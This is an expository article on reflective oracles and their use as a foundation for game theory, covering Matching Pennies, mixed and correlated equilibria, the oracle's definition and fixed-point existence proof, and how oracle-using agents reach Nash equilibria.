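# Reflective oracles and the independence of agents' actions

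## The problem of players who predict each other

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device, defined mathematically, that answers questions about what computer programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposed it as a foundation for game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several people or programs choose. Two decision-makers with such a device can each work out how the other will behave, which ordinary programs cannot do when each is trying to predict the other. In many games the agents' resulting choices are random and independent of each other, so the agents cannot reach some good joint outcomes.

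### Two programs play Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The first player wins a dollar if the sides match, and the second wins it if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues replace the people with two deterministic programs, which always do the same thing when they start from the same state. Each program has unlimited computing power and a full copy of the other's source code, so one might expect each to work out the other's move and respond to it.

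Suppose both programs predict correctly. The first is deterministic, so it shows either heads or tails. If it shows heads, the second predicts this and shows tails to win. But the first predicts the tails and would win by showing tails too, so it does not show heads after all. Tails fails in the same way, because the second would reply with heads, and the first would predict that and switch to heads. In each of the four possible pairs of moves, the losing player would have won by showing the other side of the coin, and would have shown it after a correct prediction. So no pair of moves is consistent with both players predicting correctly.

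The obvious way to predict a program is to run a copy of it. If both programs do this, the first simulates the second, the simulated second simulates the first, and so on without end. Every layer waits for the layer below it, so neither program ever shows a coin. More computing power doesn't help, because the chain of simulations never ends. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to deduce which cup Westley has poisoned from what Westley will expect Vizzini to expect. The problem doesn't arise if only one of the programs simulates the other. Against an opponent that always shows heads, for example, the simulation stops at once and the simulator wins.

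To simulate how the second program plays against it, the first program must give the simulated program its own source code, so it needs a copy of that code. It can't just contain its whole text as a quotation, since the quotation would have to contain a further quotation, without end. Programmers solve this by *quining*: the program stores part of its text once and uses it twice, as instructions and as data. An English version is the command: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it writes out the command itself. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can always do something of this kind. The theorem also allows two programs to have access to each other's code, as Fallenstein and colleagues note, so self-reference isn't what makes the set-up fail.

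The economist Ken Binmore had described the obstacle almost three decades earlier, in a passage from *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He imagines that the machines exchange Gödel numbers, which are whole numbers that each encode the full text of a program, before play. A universal Turing machine (a program that can run any other program) can then predict the opposing machine. But he wrote that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He took this to be the sense in which perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

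### Why a halting oracle does not help

One natural response is to give the players a better predictor than simulation. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that a program can consult and that correctly answers one type of question, even if no program could compute the answers. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which determines whether an ordinary program ever stops. A player could use it to predict whether an ordinary opponent will show heads, without waiting for a simulation to finish. The player would write a small program that runs the opponent, stops if the opponent shows heads and otherwise loops forever, and then ask the oracle whether that program stops.

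If both players have the halting oracle, however, each player's behaviour depends on the oracle's answers, and the oracle covers only programs that never consult it. A stronger oracle could cover programs that use the halting oracle, so a player with the stronger oracle could predict a player with the weaker one, but not vice versa. If both players had the stronger oracle, it would not cover either of them.

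Suppose instead that an oracle gave a definite and correct answer to whether any given program outputs 1, including programs that consult the oracle. Then someone could write a program D that obtains its own source code by quining, asks the oracle whether D outputs 1, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer would be false, so no such oracle exists. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and Fallenstein and colleagues compare it to the liar's paradox. The same paradox arises between two players in Matching Pennies, where the first player wins by copying the second player's move and the second wins by reversing the first's. If both succeeded, each move would have to be the opposite of itself.

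The argument assumes that the oracle's answer is definite. If the oracle answered yes half the time and no half the time, D would have no fixed answer to contradict. Game theorists had long before let their players randomize in a similar way, though for different reasons.

### Mixed strategies and their price

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a game as having at least a set of players, and a set of actions and a utility function for each player. Utility is a number that represents how much a player prefers an outcome. In Matching Pennies, for example, it could be 1 for winning the dollar and 0 for missing it. When outcomes are uncertain, a rational player in this theory maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions,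 such as heads with probability 60% and tails with 40%. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action.

Let the second player show heads with probability q. The first player then has expected utility q from heads and 1 − q from tails. If q is 0.6, heads is the first player's *best response*, the action with the highest expected utility given the other player's strategy. But if the first player is certain to show heads, the second player's best response is tails, which makes q 0 rather than 0.6. Every q other than one half leads to a contradiction in the same way. If q is one half, heads and tails are equally good for the first player, who may as well toss a coin too, which leaves the second player indifferent as well.

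The pair of fair coin tosses is the only Nash equilibrium of Matching Pennies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, randomised independently, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others. The coin tosses remove the contradiction because each player can predict the other perfectly, in the sense of knowing the right probabilities, and still have no reason to change strategy. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, so the contradiction can be avoided in all such games.

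Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a game theorist has to begin with an explicit list of players, although a real player is a physical object like a rock or a cloud, and the world comes with no such list. An agent with a good model of its surroundings should find other agents in that model, following the same laws as everything else. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, wanted other agents' acts to be "just facts about an uncertain world", like chance events and natural disasters. For Turing machines in a computable world, the diagonal argument is an obstacle to taking that literally. Game theorists avoid the argument by assigning probabilities to the players from outside, without describing a process inside the world that arrives at them.

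Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, raises a related objection. Each of two players has reason to play the equilibrium only if the other will, and he grants that many will find this reasoning "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". The problem is worse when a game has several equilibria. If Ann and Bob each gain 1 by both going left or both going right, and nothing otherwise, both arrangements are equilibria and nothing in the definition favours either. Wyeth and colleagues similarly object that it is unclear why players would learn to play any particular equilibrium.

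### Choosing by causal consequences

If other players are part of the world, an agent needs no special rule for games, only a rule for acting in a world it can model. Fallenstein and colleagues adopt causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. In their example, a small world program pays $20 if the agent outputs 0 and $15 if it outputs 1. To evaluate an action, the agent works out what the world program would return if that action replaced its actual output. Output 0 leads to $20, so a CDT agent that prefers more money outputs 0.

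Neither player's move in Matching Pennies causes the other's, so CDT holds the opponent's strategy fixed when comparing moves. The definition of a best response does the same, which is why CDT and Nash equilibrium fit together so readily. But when the players predict each other well, an agent's own choice is evidence about the opponent's. James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, whose work Fallenstein and colleagues discuss, deal with this by a condition called self-ratification. An action ratifies itself if it still has the best causal consequences after the agent has taken into account the evidence that it is taking that action. Showing heads does not ratify itself, because an accurate opponent has probably foreseen it and will show tails, and against tails the first player does better with tails. Tossing a fair coin does ratify itself. Decision theory can therefore arrive at the mixed strategy on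 its own, although the condition does not provide a machine that could carry out the prediction.

### Independent and correlated play

Nash equilibrium assumes that players randomise independently, so the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities. Such a joint distribution is called a product distribution. For example, two fair coins tossed in different rooms produce each of the four possible results with probability 1/4. This restriction is harmless in Matching Pennies, but in other games it rules out outcomes that every player would welcome.

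Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards an intersection from different streets. Each can stop or go, with these utilities (driver 1's first):

| | Driver 2 stops | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

There are three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other stops, which always favours the same driver. In the third, each driver goes with probability one half. That is fair, but the two crash a quarter of the time and each has an expected utility of only 2.5. A traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, based on a fair coin toss, prevents crashes and raises each driver's expected utility to 3. Neither has a reason to disobey. A driver who sees red knows that the other sees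 green, and so gets 1 by stopping and 0 by going, while a driver who sees green gets 5 by going and 4 by stopping.

The traffic light is a *correlated equilibrium*, a joint distribution over the players' actions in which no player, after learning their own action, can gain by deviating while the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the joint distribution is a product of separate distributions, one for each player. Drivers who choose independently cannot reproduce the light's distribution, whatever probabilities they use. The light never tells both drivers to stop, so one of them would need to have zero probability of stopping, but the light stops each driver half the time. *Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) makes the same point with a version in which a crash costs each driver 100 and going alone is worth 1. In the mixed equilibrium of that game, each driver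 stops with probability 100/101 and has an expected utility of zero, whereas the light gives each an expected utility of one half.

Aumann explains that mixed and correlated strategies differ in what the players observe. In both, each player bases an action on a random event, but the events are independent with mixed strategies and need not be with correlated ones. A shared event doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, though. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 2 each. They could average 3 each by letting one public coin toss decide who defects while the other cooperates. But the player assigned to cooperate would do better by defecting, so the scheme is not an equilibrium.

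Aumann also argued that rationality alone leads to correlated equilibrium, not to Nash's narrower notion. He assumed that players start from the same probabilities over all possible states of the world, differ only in what they have learned since, and each maximise expected utility given that information, and that all of this is common knowledge. Their actions then form a correlated equilibrium. The shared starting point is a strong assumption. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) reached a similar conclusion without assuming it. They required that the players, as a group, not accept bets that an outside observer could exploit at no risk. The outcomes that meet this requirement are those with positive probability in some correlated equilibrium.

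None of this shows that players that are programs could carry out the reasoning. Can anything make their predictions of each other consistent, perhaps an oracle that sometimes answers at random? If so, would their actions be correlated, like those of drivers at a traffic light, or independent, like those of drivers who each toss their own coin?

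## How a reflective oracle answers questions about its own users

A reflective oracle can give consistent answers about programs that use it because it may answer at random where any definite answer would be false. Fallenstein and colleagues define it for *probabilistic oracle machines*. These are ordinary programs that can also flip a coin that lands heads with any chosen rational probability, such as 3/10, and ask questions of an oracle, written O, whose answers may be random.

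### The definition

A *query* to the oracle is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. Roughly, the oracle answers 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p when run with this same oracle, and 0 if not. The basic definition covers only machines that stop with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

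- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no with certainty.

If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, neither condition applies and the oracle may answer yes with any probability. For example, if a machine C tosses a fair coin and outputs 1 for heads, the oracle must answer yes to (C, 0.4) and no to (C, 0.6). It may answer yes to (C, 0.5) always, never, or 13% of the time. The forum post *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* describes this as a degree of freedom in the definition.

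*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains how a program can use binary search to find out how another program behaves. The program asks the oracle about the threshold 0.5, then about 0.75 after a yes or 0.25 after a no, halving the range each time. Ten queries narrow the range to about 0.001. If a threshold equals the true probability, the oracle may answer randomly, but the search still converges on that probability. For C, whose probability is 0.5, a yes at 0.5 is followed by noes that narrow the range towards 0.5 from above, and a no is followed by yeses that narrow it from below.

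However, the search never finds the exact probability, and the definition depends on this. If an oracle returned a definite number for each machine's probability of outputting 1, a program could ask for its own number and then act so that the number was wrong, as the program D in the previous section did with any definite answer. Wyeth and colleagues point out that randomising at the threshold hides the exact value and so avoids the contradiction.

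Fallenstein and colleagues add that separate calls to the oracle are independent random events, even when the query is the same. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) also uses fresh randomness for each call. If the oracle answers yes to (C, 0.5) half the time, a program that asks twice gets two yeses with probability 1/4. This assumption is useful because the probability of a yes to each query then describes the oracle completely. The two conditions don't require this independence, but it is why agents that use the oracle act independently of each other.

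### A machine that contradicts the oracle

A version of D can send its question to a reflective oracle. Let L be the machine that obtains its own code by quining, queries the oracle on (L, 0.5), and outputs 1 minus the answer.

Suppose a machine L asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is less than 0.5, L outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes. That would make x equal to 1, contradicting the assumption. If x is more than 0.5, L outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always answer no, which would make x equal to 0, again a contradiction. So x must be 0.5. L then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle may randomise at that threshold. Leike, Taylor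 and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss.

The oracle's random answers aren't always fair coin tosses, because the right probability depends on what the machine does with the answer. Suppose a similar machine asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. By the same reasoning, its probability of outputting 1 must be exactly 0.3, so the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time.

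### A machine that repeats the oracle's answer

Let S be the machine that asks (S, 0.5) and outputs whatever the oracle answers. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, S outputs 1 with probability x. A value of 0.8 fails because S would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, not 80% of the time. Every other value between 0.5 and 1 fails for the same reason, and a value between 0 and 0.5 fails because the oracle would have to answer no every time. The remaining values, 0, 0.5 and 1, all work. For example, if the oracle always answers yes, S always outputs 1 and the answer is correct.

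There is therefore more than one reflective oracle, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one to another. The oracle's answer about S causes the behaviour that makes the answer true. Someone who knew S's full code and knew that the oracle was reflective still couldn't tell what S would do without knowing which reflective oracle it used.

The reflective oracles also do not form a convex set, meaning that the average of two reflective oracles is not always a reflective oracle. Averaging an oracle that uses 0 for S's query with one that uses 0.5 gives 0.25, which is not allowed. Averaging 0 with 1 gives 0.5, which is allowed for that query, but the averaged oracle then answers the query (S, 0.25) incorrectly. The oracle that uses 0 always answers no to (S, 0.25) and the one that uses 1 always answers yes, so their average answers yes half the time. But S now outputs 1 with probability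 0.5, which is above 0.25, so the oracle should always answer yes.

The forum post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* attributes this to the same cause as the non-convexity of the set of Nash equilibria. In Ann and Bob's game from the previous section, where each gains 1 if they go the same way, each goes left with the same probability in equilibrium, and that probability can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, as for S.

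According to the same post, there is also no continuous way in general to match machines with reflective oracles. One example is a machine that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5. With probability 0.2 the machine repeats the answer, and otherwise it tosses a coin that gives 1 with probability c. If c is below 0.375, the oracle must answer no, because even a certain yes would leave the machine's probability of outputting 1 below 0.5. If c is above 0.625, the oracle must answer yes. Between these values, the oracle can consistently answer no, answer yes, or answer randomly with one particular probability of yes, which falls as c rises. So as c increases gradually from 0 to 1, the oracle's answer has to jump at some point.

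### Why a reflective oracle exists

L and S each ask only about themselves, but a reflective oracle has to be right about infinitely many machines at once, including machines that ask about each other in long loops. It isn't obvious that such an oracle can exist. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one does by showing that there is a *fixed point*, an assignment of probabilities that stays the same when every machine runs on the oracle answers those probabilities imply.

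The proof uses two lists of probabilities. *query* gives the probability that the oracle answers yes for each machine and threshold. *eval* gives the probability that each machine outputs 1. The lists start as guesses and may contradict each other. An update rule maps each pair of lists to the new pairs that would be consistent with it.

In the new query list, the rule sets query(M, p) to 1 if eval(M) is greater than p and to 0 if eval(M) is less than p. If they are equal, query(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.

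The rule builds the new eval list by following each machine's computation for one step. The contents of a machine's memory count as part of the machine, so a machine that has taken one step is a different machine with its own entry in the list.

| What M does next | New value of eval(M) |
|---|---|
| Takes an ordinary step and becomes N | eval(N) |
| Flips a coin, becoming N with probability r and N′ otherwise | r × eval(N) + (1 − r) × eval(N′) |
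| Asks the oracle (K, p), becoming N after a no and N′ after a yes | (1 − q) × eval(N) + q × eval(N′), where q is query(K, p) |
| Stops with output 1 | 1 |
| Stops with output 0 | 0 |
| Stops with any other output | any number from 0 to 1 |

The rule assumes that oracle calls are independent, so it treats each one as a coin flip that comes up yes with probability q. If earlier answers could affect later ones, a single number q would not be enough to describe the calls.

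The proof can't simply repeat the update until the numbers settle, because with some machines, such as L, they may never settle. L outputs 1 after a no and 0 after a yes, so the new eval(L) is 1 minus the old query(L, 0.5). If the query starts at 1 and eval(L) at 0, the update gives 0 and 0, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 1, then 1 and 0 again, and the cycle repeats. But if both numbers are 0.5, they can stay there. Since eval(L) equals the threshold, the rule allows any new value for the query, including 0.5, and the new eval(L) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

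We can show this on a graph with a machine's probability of outputting 1 on the horizontal axis and the oracle's probability of answering yes, for the threshold 0.5, on the vertical axis. The answers that the rule allows form a step that runs along the bottom of the graph up to 0.5, goes straight up at 0.5, and continues along the top. The behaviour of L is a downward-sloping line that crosses the step once, halfway up the vertical part. The behaviour of S is an upward-sloping line that meets the step in three places, which are the three consistent answers. Without the vertical part, the line for L would pass through the gap without meeting the step.

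Fallenstein and colleagues use Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a fixed point exists for all machines together. Game theorists also use this theorem to prove that Nash equilibria exist. It applies to a *correspondence*, a rule that can give several permitted results for one starting point. A fixed point of a correspondence is a starting point that is among its own permitted results. Because the lists have infinitely many entries, the proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, which Ky Fan published in 1952.

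Fan's version first requires the set of possible starting points to be convex and compact. Here the starting points are all pairs of lists with entries from 0 to 1, whether or not they describe a reflective oracle. This set is convex because averaging two such pairs entry by entry gives another. It is also compact, which here means that any infinite sequence of pairs contains a subsequence in which every entry converges. This follows from Tychonoff's theorem, because each entry stays between 0 and 1.

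The theorem also places three requirements on the update rule:

- **At least one result is always permitted.** The rule sets one requirement for each entry of the new lists, and some number from 0 to 1 always meets it. The formulas for coin flips and oracle calls are weighted averages of numbers from 0 to 1, so they stay in that range.
- **The permitted results form a convex set.** Each new entry either has a single required value or can be anything from 0 to 1, so the average of two permitted results is also permitted. This would fail if the oracle could only give a definite yes or a definite no at the threshold, since 0 and 1 would be permitted but not their average.
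- **The correspondence has a closed graph.** Suppose that a sequence of starting points converges to a limit, and that a permitted result of each one converges to a limit too. The second limit must then be a permitted result of the first.

To check that the graph is closed, take a convergent sequence of points in it. Each formula for eval involves only sums and products of a few entries, so it still holds in the limit. For query, suppose eval(M) is above p in the limit. Then it is above p from some point in the sequence onwards, so the new query(M, p) is 1 from then on and in the limit. The same argument works below p. If eval(M) is exactly p in the limit, any answer is permitted. A rule that required a fair coin toss at the threshold would fail here, because the answer would stay at 1 as eval(M) approached p from above, but the rule would require 0.5 at p itself.

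So the update rule has a fixed point. We still need to show that its eval list is true, since so far we know only that it is consistent from one step to the next. Fallenstein and colleagues extend this consistency to any number of steps by induction. For every time limit, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within the limit, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within it. If M is certain to stop, these two bounds meet as the limit grows, so eval(M) is M's true probability of outputting 1. The query list gives the right answers about eval(M), so it describes a reflective oracle.

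They also prove a stronger version of the theorem, in which one can fix the answers to some queries in advance and find an oracle that satisfies the two conditions on all the others. For example, one can choose 0, 0.5 or 1 for the query that S makes. Each is correct for S whatever the other answers are, so each belongs to some complete reflective oracle.

### Machines that may never stop

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The argument above shows only that its eval value lies between 0.3 and 0.5. To cover such machines, Fallenstein and colleagues strengthen the conditions:

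- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes with certainty.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no with certainty.

For this machine, the oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. If a machine is certain to stop, its probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 add up to 1, so the new conditions are equivalent to the original ones.

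Later definitions differ on what the oracle may do in the gap between 0.3 and 0.5. The fixed-point proof produces an oracle with a single cutoff somewhere in the gap, such as 0.4. This oracle answers yes below the cutoff and no above it, and can randomise only at the cutoff. Wyeth and colleagues call this a *step* reflective oracle, and Kusum uses the same definition. Leike and colleagues let the oracle randomise anywhere in the gap, so a binary search can end at different points on different runs, and they take the average. Wyeth and colleagues found that this looser definition is hard to extend to machines with more than two possible outputs. With the step version, they could give each output its own cutoff and require the cutoffs to add up to 1.

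A cutoff of 0.4 divides the missing probability of 0.2 between the two outputs, so that the machine counts as outputting 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. Kusum's theory of prediction relies on this division because it gives every machine, including those that sometimes run forever, output probabilities that sum to 1. But the cutoff is arbitrary. For a machine that never outputs anything, the oracle can use any cutoff from 0 to 1.

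Fallenstein's early versions handled such machines differently. Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata, traced their development (jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*). Fallenstein began with a formula in mathematical logic that could express which statements were true, including some about itself. Christiano commented that Turing machines could replace the logic, and Fallenstein then defined an oracle that answered 0 about any program that might run forever with some oracle. A later version dropped this rule and let programs output a stream of bits. Fallenstein then found that an oracle for single bits was enough, since a program can ask about each bit given the ones before it.

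Taylor first made the link to Nash equilibria in a comment. In February 2015 she posted a draft paper on it, written with Fallenstein, and credited its variant of the oracle to a comment by Christiano (jessicata, 2015, *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*). The three published their joint paper later that year.

### How far a program can compute the oracle

The existence proof gives no method for finding the oracle's answers, and no program can calculate their probabilities to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, a machine could calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes to a query about that machine, then do the opposite of the more likely answer. Because the calculation involves no randomness, the machine would always give the same output, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer. The machine's output would then make that answer false. A machine that queries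 the oracle instead doesn't create this contradiction, because the oracle can randomise its answer.

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are nevertheless *limit-computable*. For each answer, a program can produce an endless series of guesses that approach the right value, though in general nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

The program lists all possible queries and works in stages. At stage 3, for example, it gives each of the first three queries a probability in eighths. It tests these guesses by running the machines in those queries for three steps, discarding any run that takes longer or asks a query further down the list. The test allows for rounding, so it never rejects the rounded answers of a real reflective oracle. If the guesses pass, the program moves to stage 4, where it adds a fourth query, works in sixteenths and can change each earlier guess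 by at most 1/16. If none of the guesses allowed at stage 4 pass the test, the program goes back and tries different earlier guesses.

The program always has a guess left to try, because at least one reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every test. Each stage has finitely many possible guesses, so the program returns to it only finitely often, and its guesses eventually settle on a path that leads to a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues present this as a constructive alternative to the original proof, which they note uses the axiom of choice, but their argument that the search can always continue still relies on that proof. Wyeth and colleagues extended the method to step oracles and to machines with more than two outputs.

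Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the cutoffs for machines that never output anything can encode any information. For example, a machine might read a number and then run forever. An oracle could use a cutoff of 0 or 1 for each number, and so store any infinite sequence of zeros and ones. There are more such sequences than there are programs, so no program can compute most of them, even in the limit.

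For the same reason, a particular reflective oracle could store the answers to the halting problem for programs to look up. But Leike and colleagues proved that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, it would work with a limit-computable oracle. A machine could then use the halting answers to find out when the guesses for that oracle would stop changing by more than a small amount. This would let the machine calculate the oracle's answer about the machine and do the opposite, which leads to the same contradiction.

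An ordinary computer can find a reflective oracle's answers to a finite set of queries if the machines in the set ask only queries from the set and make a limited number of calls. Fallenstein and colleagues turn such a set into a game and show that any Nash equilibrium gives a reflective oracle for the set. Each query (M, p) has a player who chooses yes or no. The player gets p for choosing no. Choosing yes gives the player, on average, the probability that M outputs 1. So yes is the better choice exactly when that probability is above p, and the player can mix yes and no when the probability equals p. Further players represent repeated calls. With ten queries and at most three calls per machine, the game has 70 players.

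The method based on games applies if the oracle answers only short queries about machines that run quickly, since there are finitely many of these. The time limit has to cover whole chains of queries, so that a machine can ask only about machines with no more time than it has. If each machine were limited separately, a machine could run a long program for n steps and, if the program had not finished, ask the oracle about a copy of itself that runs for 2n steps. Each copy would stay within its own limit, but the chain of copies could follow the program for as long as it ran.

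An oracle with these limits would still be powerful. Suppose a machine picks a 20-digit binary code at random and outputs 1 if the code solves some puzzle. If any code works, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least 1 in 1,048,576. A program can therefore use a single query with a threshold of 1 in 2,000,000 to learn whether the puzzle has a solution, instead of trying the codes one by one.

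## How agents with the oracle reach a Nash equilibrium

A reflective oracle answers yes-or-no questions about programs, so an agent that uses one to make decisions has to turn "which action is best?" into such a question. Fallenstein and colleagues do this with a small program that tosses a biased coin, which favours 1 exactly when action 1 is the better choice. The agent asks the oracle which way the coin is biased and acts on the answer. When several such agents share a world, their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

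### Turning a decision into a query

The construction starts with a world program, W, which simulates the agent and its surroundings and returns a description of what happened. If the agent doesn't know the laws of physics or the initial state of the world, W first picks a hypothesis at random, using the agent's probabilities, and then simulates a world where it is true. The oracle has to answer questions about whatever W simulates, so every hypothesis must be a program that uses the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest imagining a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to local rules, which here can include calls to the oracle.

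The agent's program A runs inside W and outputs an action, 0 or 1. A second program, W_A(a), models what each action would cause by simulating the same world with A's output replaced by a. If a is the action A actually takes, W_A(a) must give the same result as W. This condition doesn't determine what W_A returns for the other action. Causal decision theory determines that result by changing only the agent's output and its effects. In the earlier example, W_A(0) returns $20 and W_A(1) returns $15.

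The agent also has a utility function u, a table that assigns each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. The range doesn't matter, since stretching or shifting utilities never changes which action is best. In the dollar example, we can divide the payment by 20, so $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75.

The agent can't reliably compare its actions by running W_A(0) and W_A(1) many times and averaging the utilities. If the world contains another agent that does the same, the two simulate each other forever. Even when the agent is alone, the worse action can get the higher average over a finite number of runs if the two actions' expected utilities are nearly equal.

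Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a comparison machine, E, which runs each simulation only once:

1. E runs W_A(1) and looks up the utility of the result.
2. It runs W_A(0) and looks up that utility too.
3. It calculates (u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1)/2.
4. It tosses a coin that lands heads with this probability, and outputs 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

The difference between the two utilities lies between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and then halving maps it to the range from 0 to 1, so it can serve as a probability, and maps a difference of zero to 1/2. In the dollar example, the formula gives (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375.

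The agent A is a single oracle query, O(E, 1/2), about whether the machine E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The agent outputs 1 if the oracle answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Since E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, a reflective oracle must answer no, so the agent outputs 0 and gets the $20.

Neither the agent nor E calculates an expected utility; the averaging happens across E's possible runs. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to the payments above and 0.4 to a world where output 0 pays $10 and output 1 pays $20. The expected utility of action 0 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and that of action 1 is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85. On any one run, E might draw the first hypothesis for one action and the second for the other. But the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so over all possible runs E outputs 1 with probability (0.85 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.525.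 Because this overall probability is above 0.5, the oracle must answer yes, and the agent takes action 1, the better action.

### Why the oracle's answer is the best action

Fallenstein and colleagues prove, as Theorem 3.1 of their paper, that the agent takes a utility-maximising action if and only if the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). Let U₁ and U₀ be the expected utilities of the two actions. E then outputs 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2, and there are three cases:

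- If U₁ is greater than U₀, this probability is above 1/2. A reflective oracle must answer yes, and an agent that maximises utility must output 1.
- If U₁ is less than U₀, the probability is below 1/2. The oracle must answer no, and the agent must output 0.
- If they are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2. The oracle may answer either way with any probability, and the agent may take either action with any probability.

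Since the agent's output is the oracle's answer, the two requirements are the same in every case, which proves the theorem in both directions.

The size of the advantage does not affect the oracle's answer. If action 1 is better by a billionth, E's probability is above 1/2 by half a billionth, and the oracle must still answer yes every time. In the third case, the oracle's freedom to randomise does no harm, because it arises only when both actions are equally good for the agent. The agent's own code contains no coin toss, so any randomness in its actions comes from the oracle's answer.

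Benja Fallenstein, posting as Benya_Fallenstein (2014), had used the same three cases a year earlier in *Topological truth predicates*. There, the agent consults a random device about two logical sentences, one stating that the first action is strictly better than the second, and the other stating the reverse. The device must favour whichever sentence is true, and can do anything if both are false. This is a weak general account of truth, because the device favouring a sentence shows only that the other is false, not that the favoured one is true. That is enough for the agent, because an action is safe to take whenever the alternative is not strictly better.

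The theorem concerns only one query, so it would hold even if the oracle were wrong about every other machine. The agent would still choose well, because E runs its simulations with the same oracle, including its errors. If another program in the world acts on a false answer, that behaviour appears in the simulations.

An agent with more than two actions compares action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, then the winner of that comparison with action 3, and so on. With utilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, for example, action 1 beats action 0 and then action 2. Ten actions take nine queries. Each comparison keeps an action at least as good as the one it drops, so the last one left is among the best. Fallenstein and colleagues say that this doesn't substantially change the analysis, and they use two actions in the rest of their argument.

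### Several agents in one world

W can contain other programs, including agents that use the oracle in the same way. Suppose there are n agents, A₁ to Aₙ, and a program F that takes their actions and returns the outcome. For A₁, the counterfactual world W₁(a) is F with a as A₁'s action and the other agents' programs running as usual. Each agent Aᵢ has its own utility function and comparison machine Eᵢ, and it outputs the oracle's answer about Eᵢ.

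With two players, E₁ runs W₁, which runs A₂, which queries the oracle about E₂. E₂ runs W₂, which runs A₁, which queries the oracle about E₁. These programs refer to each other in a circle, which Kleene's theorem permits. The circle no longer causes an endless computation, because A₂, when run inside W₁, calls the oracle once and then stops, and E₂ does not have to be run to get the answer. The only remaining circularity is that the oracle's probabilities must be correct about both machines at once, and the fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an oracle exists.

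For any oracle, let sᵢ be the probability that player i takes action 1. By Theorem 4.1 of the paper, these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium of the players' game if and only if the oracle is reflective on all n queries (E₁, 1/2) to (Eₙ, 1/2).

The proof applies the single-agent theorem to each player in turn. When E₁ simulates the world, the other agents choose by making their own calls to the oracle, so they act independently, with player 2 taking action 1 with probability s₂, player 3 with probability s₃, and so on. The expected utility of W₁(a) is therefore player 1's average payoff from playing a against the others' mixed strategies. By the single-agent theorem, the oracle is reflective on (E₁, 1/2) exactly when A₁ takes only actions that maximise this payoff, that is, when player 1's strategy is a best response. The same holds for the other players, so the oracle is reflective on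 all the players' queries exactly when every strategy is a best response, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

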